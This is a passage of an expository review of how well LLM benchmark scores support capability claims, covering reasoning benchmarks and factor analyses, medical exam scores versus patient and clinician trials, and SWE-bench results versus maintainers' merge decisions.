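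Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems whose creators called it useful for probing "informal reasoning". The creators acknowledged that the problems also test reading comprehension, and a model can fail them through bad arithmetic alone. Models have done markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with its use as evidence of general logical reasoning.

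The reviewers recorded what authors wrote about their benchmarks and did not test how well the scores predict anything. The review therefore can't support the harsher conclusion that *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) draws from it, that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". A benchmark might predict other results very well even if it has no stated rationale. Having one doesn't guarantee that it will, since the rationale could be just an argument that the tasks resemble real ones.

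### Freiesleben's case for starting with a network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks benchmark authors should set out a network of how reasoning relates to simple tasks and to other abilities before they write any questions. He objects that they now write a test first and then name the ability it measures. He takes the idea of the network from Cronbach and Meehl, and defends it against psychologists' two later accounts of validity.

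Borsboom's causal account requires an attribute to exist and to cause the test scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show this for reasoning in a language model. Researchers have traced mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding two numbers, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Defenders of the causal account could respond that people should stop attributing abilities to models, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talking about abilities helps people describe and predict what models do. They could also say that the ability is the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of problem does not cause its behaviour on another, so this response leaves only a pattern of correlations, which is close to what Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

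Messick and Kane focus on whether evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. He has a different complaint about them, which is that their approach helps someone check an interpretation but does little to clarify what "reasoning" is. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting theoretical network.

Freiesleben bases his example on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which arranges human mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging whether a syllogism is valid. The middle layer consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the capacity to keep information in mind while using it). The top layer is a general factor that accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities.

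To test a language model's reasoning, a researcher would first build a benchmark for each narrow task under "reasoning". The questions should represent the task fairly and be absent from the model's training data, and two independently written benchmarks for the same task should give similar results. If someone wants to use the scores for a practical purpose, such as choosing a model to fill in tax forms, the researcher should also check that the scores predict success at that task. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. The network predicts that, across many models, this score will rise with working memory and show little relation to emotional intelligence. If either prediction fails, the researcher has to revise the benchmarks or the network.

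The advantage of this procedure is that a claim about reasoning can fail it. Averaging a dozen tests labelled "reasoning" gives a number whatever the data look like. But passing the checks wouldn't show that anything inside the model should be called reasoning, because other causes could produce correlations of the right size. Freiesleben concedes this and claims only that agreement with the network partly justifies using human vocabulary.

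### Whether a human network fits language models

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describes people, so it may not fit language models. Freiesleben replies that a mature theory is a sensible place to start, and that a human network keeps "reasoning" close to what people mean when they apply the word to one another. He accepts that the network for language models may differ.

Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, is more sceptical. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers can't apply a whole system of abilities from cognitive science to language models without distorting it. A model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in it, predicts a good deal of its performance, and people have no counterpart to it. Developers also release mainly the models that did well in their own trials, and each year's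 models differ greatly from the previous year's, so a sample of models is not much like a sample of people.

Kearns describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and assigned the benchmark tasks to human abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge and reading. This grouping did not fit the scores acceptably. The scores did fit a structure with two factors and no separate one for reasoning. One factor was common to all the benchmarks and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the smaller one combined reading and writing with subject knowledge.

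Freiesleben could fairly answer that these benchmarks were never meant to represent the human abilities, and that his procedure begins by writing better benchmarks. He also recommends that when theory and data conflict, researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first. That advice is reasonable given what Bean and colleagues found, but if researchers always blamed the benchmark, no unfavourable result could count against the network.

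His two reasons for using a human network also conflict when the data don't fit it. If researchers revise the network to suit language models, "reasoning" no longer means what readers think it means. If they keep the human network, they may find that no model has an ability that fits it. The human network is therefore safer as a hypothesis than as a definition. Researchers can state in advance which correlations they expect, and stop calling the ability "reasoning" if those correlations don't appear.

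### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim that a benchmark result is meant to support. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that result supports the claim that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions much more strongly than the claim that it has reached expert human reasoning in mathematics. They call textbook accuracy a criterion, because a tester can measure it directly, and mathematical reasoning a construct, because a tester can only infer it.

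Under this framework, three claims that people might make from a high GPQA score each need different evidence. The narrowest is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This needs evidence that the questions cover those subjects fairly and, if the claim extends to other settings, that the results carry over to them. A broader claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions generally. GPQA scores would then have to predict results on another measure, such as the exams that doctoral students take, and GPQA's creators had not shown that they do. The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability that transfers beyond current human specialisms. For that, GPQA scores would have to correlate with other measures of reasoning and be distinguishable from measures of knowledge and memorisation. Stanford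 HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the framework to asking what the claim is, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects them.

This approach is more permissive than Freiesleben's. If a university finds that GPQA scores predict a model's marks on the university's own exams, it can use the scores without deciding what reasoning is. Both approaches require a network for the broadest claim, but Salaudeen and colleagues say AI researchers don't yet have one.

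The shortcut works only for outcomes that somebody has measured. Nobody has tested language models on most of the tasks people use them for, so users have to guess how well a model will do from a general impression of what it is good at. Cronbach and Meehl's counsellor, who had to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, was in the same position. The word "reasoning" would help users if models that did well on some of the tasks it covers also tended to do well on the others.

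### How a common factor comes out of many scores

To look for such groups, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly every pair of columns correlates. Factor analysis then tries to explain the correlations by a small number of unobserved variables. With a single factor, the model for each score is

score = loading × factor + error

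where the loading belongs to the benchmark, the factor value belongs to the language model, and the error covers everything peculiar to that benchmark. With scores and factor in standard units, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, as Spearman proposed for human tests. If large correlations remain after the single factor has done its work, the analyst adds another.

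A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variation as possible. It makes no allowance for error, so if one benchmark rewards models for following an odd instruction about format, the method counts that as part of their ability.

If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component captures (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variation in scores. Kearns analysed 19 groups of tasks with an average correlation of 0.64. If every correlation equalled that average, the first component would capture 66% of the variation, so a single number per model would reproduce much of the table of scores. The average correlation was 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac's benchmarks and 0.56 in an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues.

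Many small abilities could produce a dominant factor like this, as Thomson argued about people. A simpler possibility for language models is that the factor mostly reflects model size.

### Separating size from capability

Kearns investigated that possibility using 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that stopped taking entries in March 2025. The models ranged from under one billion to more than 140 billion parameters. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and tracking objects as people swap them.

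Kearns thought that factor analysts had ignored model size, so their main factor could be a stand-in for it, and that computer scientists who used principal components had ignored measurement error. In his own model, a language model's capabilities depend on the logarithm of its parameter count plus a remainder, and its benchmark scores depend on those capabilities plus error. He also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, because accuracy levels off near random guessing and near 100%.

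In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Tasks such as counting objects and reading a table were prominent in the first factor, sarcasm and causal judgement in the second, and multi-step problems in the third. He concluded that the general factor was an illusion produced by the size of the AI models.

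His own figures don't support this. When he rescaled the scores but left size out of the model, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before, so the rescaling evidently broke up the dominant factor. Size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor, a large share but less than half. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Differences in training data or methods might account for some of the rest. Kearns's model also allows its factors to correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them, as it does in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

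The predictions are more informative. Kearns left out one group of tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the omitted tasks, then predicted the top 20%'s scores on those tasks. The table gives the average squared error on the rescaled scores. Every method had very large errors on one task group, which covers the sequence of events in time, so the last column excludes it.

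| Basis for the prediction | Error, all 19 task groups | Error without the events task |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Kearns's model | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and most of it came from the events task. Both methods did far better than parameter count. Scores on some tasks therefore helped to predict scores on others even when model size was already known, which is good evidence of incremental validity.

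The result may not extend to other tasks or models. All the tasks were multiple choice and came from the same collection. Many models on the leaderboard are also slight variations on one another, so the 4,395 models provide much less evidence than 4,395 independent cases would. Ilić and Gignac discarded about 85% of the models in their own sample for this reason.

### One scale for many benchmarks

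Kearns needed every model to have taken every test. That is rarely possible over longer periods, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once models score near the top. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by assuming that one number describes each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

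1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For a model with capability 2 on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 1.5, the exponent is −1.5 and the expected score is 0.82. On a harder benchmark with difficulty 3 and the same slope, the same model would score 0.18. A model with capability 3 would score 0.95 on the easier benchmark and 0.50 on the harder one. The same gain in capability raises the score by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 32 on the harder one, so raw scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

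The method links benchmarks through models evaluated on more than one. If an old model was evaluated on benchmarks A and B and a new model on B and C, their results on B put all three benchmarks on the same scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave expected scores unchanged, so a capability of 2 is meaningful only relative to other models and benchmarks on the scale.

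When the researchers fitted this model to a large collection of results, estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, although they gave the model no information about dates or computing power. This regularity makes the index more than a convenient average, but it also means that the index correlates strongly with release date.

The model gives each system one number, so it can't represent a system that reasons well but knows little. Two systems with the same number have the same expected score on every benchmark. This is an assumption of the method, so fitting the model doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are inseparable.

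### What a reasoning score adds to a general one

Suppose a general index correlates 0.6 with some outcome, and a reasoning score correlates 0.9 with the index. If the reasoning score is only another measure of general capability, it should correlate about 0.54 with the outcome (0.6 × 0.9), and adding it to the index will not improve the forecast. If it correlates 0.65 instead, the two scores together account for 42% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 36% for the index alone.

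In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were too close together or too unreliable, and compared the model rankings from the remaining 48. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks often matched those from knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched each other.

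They also predicted which individual questions a model would get right, using either one ability shared by a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would rank above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised that chance by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, the improvement should have been larger for the mixed pairs.

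The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, and for pairs made up of one benchmark of each kind, the improvement was 0.062.

Desai and colleagues found that across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When they divided the formats only into benchmarks scored by another language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer helped predict similar rankings. They also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong.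 The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

These results weaken the case for a separate reasoning label but don't refute it. The models with published sizes ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range strengthens the general factor. Differences in reasoning could stand out more among models of similar size. Many benchmarks also required the models to reply with only a number or a letter, which may have prevented some from working through the problem in writing. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing labels, but they suggest doing so as a next step. That analysis would come closest to showing whether reasoning scores add any information beyond the general factor.

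### Rankings that do not transfer

Even a good general score helps a buyer only if the model that ranks highest on the test also ranks highly elsewhere. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that rankings often don't carry over in this way for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. Its main evidence is a 149-team industrial maintenance competition that compared rankings on a public leaderboard with rankings on a hidden evaluation.

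The public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams for planning and −0.13 across 13 teams for carrying out the plans (95% interval about −0.64 to 0.45). Patel and colleagues treat the second figure as only suggestive, which is right for so few teams, although the interval excludes a strong positive correlation. Average planning scores were also 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. The public leaderboard gave the 20 planning teams only eight different scores, so it could not rank them finely.

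Patel and colleagues cite a wider comparison of six agent benchmarks, which found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 in how they ranked systems. They would count a correlation below 0.85 between original and new conditions as support for their position, provided that other criteria are also met. That threshold is generous to their position, because a ranking that correlated 0.8 with later results would be imperfect but still very useful.

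The paper proposes ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score, and testing that validity on new scenarios, different types of equipment and reworded requests. Predictive validity here is a correlation between two rankings, which describes the whole leaderboard and can't be calculated for a single agent. The proposed formula therefore starts with each agent's average score and subtracts penalties for results that vary between tasks and for a rank that changes between conditions. The formula's weights have not been set and it has not been tested. The paper reports no new experiments.

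The hidden evaluation and the tasks that Kearns predicted were also benchmarks. If a score predicts other benchmarks, that is limited evidence that it will predict practical results, because correlations don't pass reliably from one variable to the next. Suppose a reasoning score correlates 0.8 with a second benchmark, which correlates 0.6 with success at work. The correlation between the reasoning score and success at work could then be anything from 0 to 0.96. It will be high if what the two benchmarks share also matters at work, but they may agree mainly because both consist of multiple-choice questions.

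Patel and colleagues describe an experiment that breaks a score down into results closer to what a user would notice. Researchers ran an agent on 40 maintenance scenarios with extended reasoning on and then off. With reasoning on, the share of outputs that met the standard for clarity rose from 61% to 92%, and the share with invented content fell from 12% to 5%. The agent was no better at retrieving the right data or at calling on other agents in the right order, and it took about a fifth longer. The extra reasoning would be worth the wait for a maintenance engineer who needs a readable report, but not for one whose problem is missing sensor records.

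## Medical examination scores and advice to patients

News reports often mention that a language model has passed the medical licensing exam. The evidence is usually its score on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from such exams. A pass for a person is roughly 60%, and leading models now score close to 100%. Medicine is a useful field for checking a capability label because researchers have run randomised trials in which people used models that could pass, and measured what those people decided and how patients fared.

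### What a pass establishes

A licensing question typically describes a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results in a paragraph and offers a short list of answers. The question writer has already decided which facts matter and collected them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this format can overstate a model's competence and hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. If the questions were not in the training data, a pass is still good evidence that a model knows a lot of medicine and can apply it to a tidy description.

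We can infer more from a medical graduate's pass than from a model's. Graduates have spent years on wards and in clinics, where senior doctors watched them question and examine patients. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes learning to draw a diagnosis out of disorganised and incomplete information as a central aim of that training. The multiple-choice paper barely tests this skill, but people who pass usually have it because medical school teaches it alongside the material on the exam. A model learns its medicine from text, without clinical training, so treating its pass like a graduate's relies on a correlation that holds among people who went to medical school.

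### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial at Oxford of what happens when the public consults these models. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario.

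Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios were new, so no model could have memorised them. They also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history.

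The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if any of them was on the doctors' list.

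When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the AI users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of AI users succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean that about 47% of controls did. The control group and the AI users did not differ measurably in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of these answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

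### Where the exchange failed

The transcripts show that correct answers disappeared at two points. The table gives each model's results when it had the full scenario and how often it mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the best action, given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
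| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, but in only 69% when a participant described the symptoms. Participants named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Because the second drop was larger, even a model that always identified the right condition would have left much of the problem unsolved.

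Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. A doctor would have asked for the missing facts, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

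The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model advised someone in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

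Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose little better than at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Whether exams or simulated patients predicted the results

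To compare these results with exam performance, Bean and colleagues found 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with its users' success rate, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

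This is good evidence that passing an exam does not guarantee useful advice, but weaker evidence that exam scores have no predictive validity. Some scenarios had very few matching questions. The tinnitus scenario had six, so one question moved the score by 17 percentage points, and errors of that size would hide a moderate correlation. The comparison is also mainly between medical topics rather than models. A buyer wants to know whether a model with a higher exam score will give better help, and a trial of three models is too small to show this.

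Many developers test chatbots on simulated patients, which are cheaper than human volunteers. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

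Scenarios where simulated patients did better at choosing a course of action were only slightly easier for people. With GPT-4o as the adviser, people scored about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 30 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. Simulated conversations resemble consultations more than multiple-choice questions do, but in this trial they did not reliably predict how well people would do.

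The participants were healthy people reading about common illnesses. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The control group also had good alternatives, including a national health website written for the public. People with a rare disease, or without a reliable website in their language, might gain more from a model.

### Simulated cases with questions and tests

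Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has taken a test that resembles a consultation more closely than an exam does. Nori and colleagues built the test from 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The system or doctor must then ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis.

A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the published case lacks the result of a requested test, this model invents a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer and accepts it if any errors in it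 would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

MAI-DxO makes one underlying language model play five roles. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In the 2025 version, this arrangement greatly reduced costs but raised accuracy only slightly. OpenAI's o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases alone, at an estimated $7,850 per case, and 79.9% inside MAI-DxO, at an estimated $2,397 per case.

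Microsoft published newer results in Science in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on the journal's cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency department cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references were right 22% of the time on the journal's cases. The comparison did not include teams of specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard.

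The journal's cases separate models that the licensing exam does not. GPT-4o can pass licensing questions, but it solved only 49.3% of the cases, almost 30 percentage points fewer than o3. When every leading model scores near the top of an exam, the scores vary too little to predict much. Ability tests have the same problem among employees who were all hired for their high scores.

The simulation still leaves out most of what went wrong at Oxford. The model with the case file answers accurately and in clinical language, so the test measures whether a system asks for the right fact, but not whether it can get that fact from a worried person who doesn't understand the question. The system also doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept its diagnosis. Because the journal chooses cases with something interesting to find, the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a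 healthy person.

Another Science study, published in April 2026, used records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model at three moments between triage and admission to hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or close to right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. This 12-point lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's in simulation, although the two studies used different systems and scoring. Hospital staff had already gathered the information in the records, so the model did not have to get it from patients, a step at which many Oxford participants had failed.

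### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave a language model to clinicians instead of patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the notes that the clinician types during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician doesn't have to prompt it and can ignore its warnings. Penda had previously tried fixed decision trees, which could not cover the variety of patients, and an earlier language model tool that fitted less smoothly into visits.

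In a case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that could mean a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to act on it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The child's parents could not have told a chatbot about the sound, because hearing it took a stethoscope and someone trained to use one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These are relative reductions, so a clinician who would have made 100 diagnostic errors without the tool would make about 84 with it.

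The study was a collaboration between Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model, so both had an interest in a good result. The ratings also depended on the clinicians' notes. Because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, a visit could be rated higher without the patient getting better care. Only a study of patient outcomes could rule this out.

### What happened to the patients

A larger research group, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, ran that study at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. For each of 9,347 patients, an expert panel then judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

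Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. The two groups were spread very differently across the clinics, with one clinic having 23% of the AI group and 9% of the controls, and another having 2% and 13%. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where failures were common, the adjusted result is the fairer comparison. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

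Because about 98% of patients did well without AI, even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. A later calculation suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

The intermediate results were clearer. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the tool made no detectable difference to antibiotic use for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of those comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Still, clinicians' notes may have improved more than their treatment did.

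Good advice often went unused in Nairobi too. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Training evidently doesn't ensure that people use correct advice.

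### One form of use or all of them

The Oxford and Penda trials both used GPT-4o. In Britain, people using it did worse at naming conditions than people using a search engine, whereas clinical officers in Kenya recorded better diagnoses with it than without it. The trials used different releases of the model and measured different things, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. But both releases came from a model that could pass the exam, so passing can't explain why it helped one group and not the other.

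The evidence doesn't show that the exam label is reliable whenever a professional is using the model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Penda's results may be due as much to its automatic check of the notes as to the clinicians' training. Neither Penda study compared models with different exam scores, so neither shows whether a higher score would have prevented more errors.

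When no user is involved, the label does predict performance, but much better for some abilities than for others. The models in the Oxford study could generally pass licensing questions, and they also named relevant conditions in nearly all of the new written scenarios. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions but the worst at choosing where the patient should go for help, which it got right less than half the time. For a member of the public, that decision may matter more than the name of the disease.

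All of the models in these trials are now old. Current models might ask for missing symptoms more often, give steadier advice, or explain more clearly why one possibility is likelier than another. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what newer models can do, though they doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily mean better results with real users. Agweyu and colleagues likewise limit their findings to one model at one time. We therefore can't treat the 34.5% figure as the success rate of today's chatbots, and we can't use exam scores to update it, because the old models could already pass the exam.

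Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date. The study should show whether the system can get the facts it needs from real patients. To find out whether patients then make better decisions, researchers would have to follow them after the conversation, as in the Penda trial.

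## SWE-bench scores and usable software changes

In most software projects, the people who run the project (the maintainers) review proposed code changes and accept them, reject them or send them back for revision. Researchers can therefore compare coding benchmark results with maintainers' decisions. They have done this most carefully for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects that became a standard test of AI coding ability after its release in August 2024. A score of 80% means that a model "resolved" 80% of the problems.

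### How a model resolves an issue

The problems in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. When a user of a project finds a bug or wants a feature, they open an issue, a public written report. Someone then writes a change to the code and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the request and either merges it into the main code or rejects it.

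The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that people had already fixed in 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change. The evaluator applies the change and runs two sets of tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. The model never sees the tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and must still pass after the change, to show that it has not broken something else. The model resolves the issue only if every test passes.

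Some SWE-bench problems were unfair because their descriptions were vague or only one particular solution could pass their tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers to each problem, and kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

"Resolved" is about as well defined as a capability label can be, but maintainers look at much that the tests don't check. They care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, repeats something the project already has, and comes with its own documentation and tests. A change can also be wrong in a way that no test covers. And the model submits its work only once, without the comments and further attempts that a human contributor usually gets.

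### What maintainers did with changes that passed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). Researchers gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They graded its work with the projects' tests and then by hand, judging whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. The agent often wrote code that worked but couldn't be merged as it stood, because it had too few tests, ignored the project's formatting rules or was badly written.

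That study was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. Its tasks were also much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench problems that METR studied next.

For the later study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues and said whether they would merge each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

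The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR took this as the best rate anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

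The adjustment resembles Hunter's correction for disagreement between supervisors and is open to a similar objection. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as they rejected the human code, and for the same reasons. The maintainers may have recognised some human changes as part of their own project, which would make the 68% too high. Or they may have rejected some because the project's standards had changed since the merge, which is a real reason for rejection rather than noise. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. METR also tried a laxer standard, accepting a change if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' rates were still roughly half their test scores.

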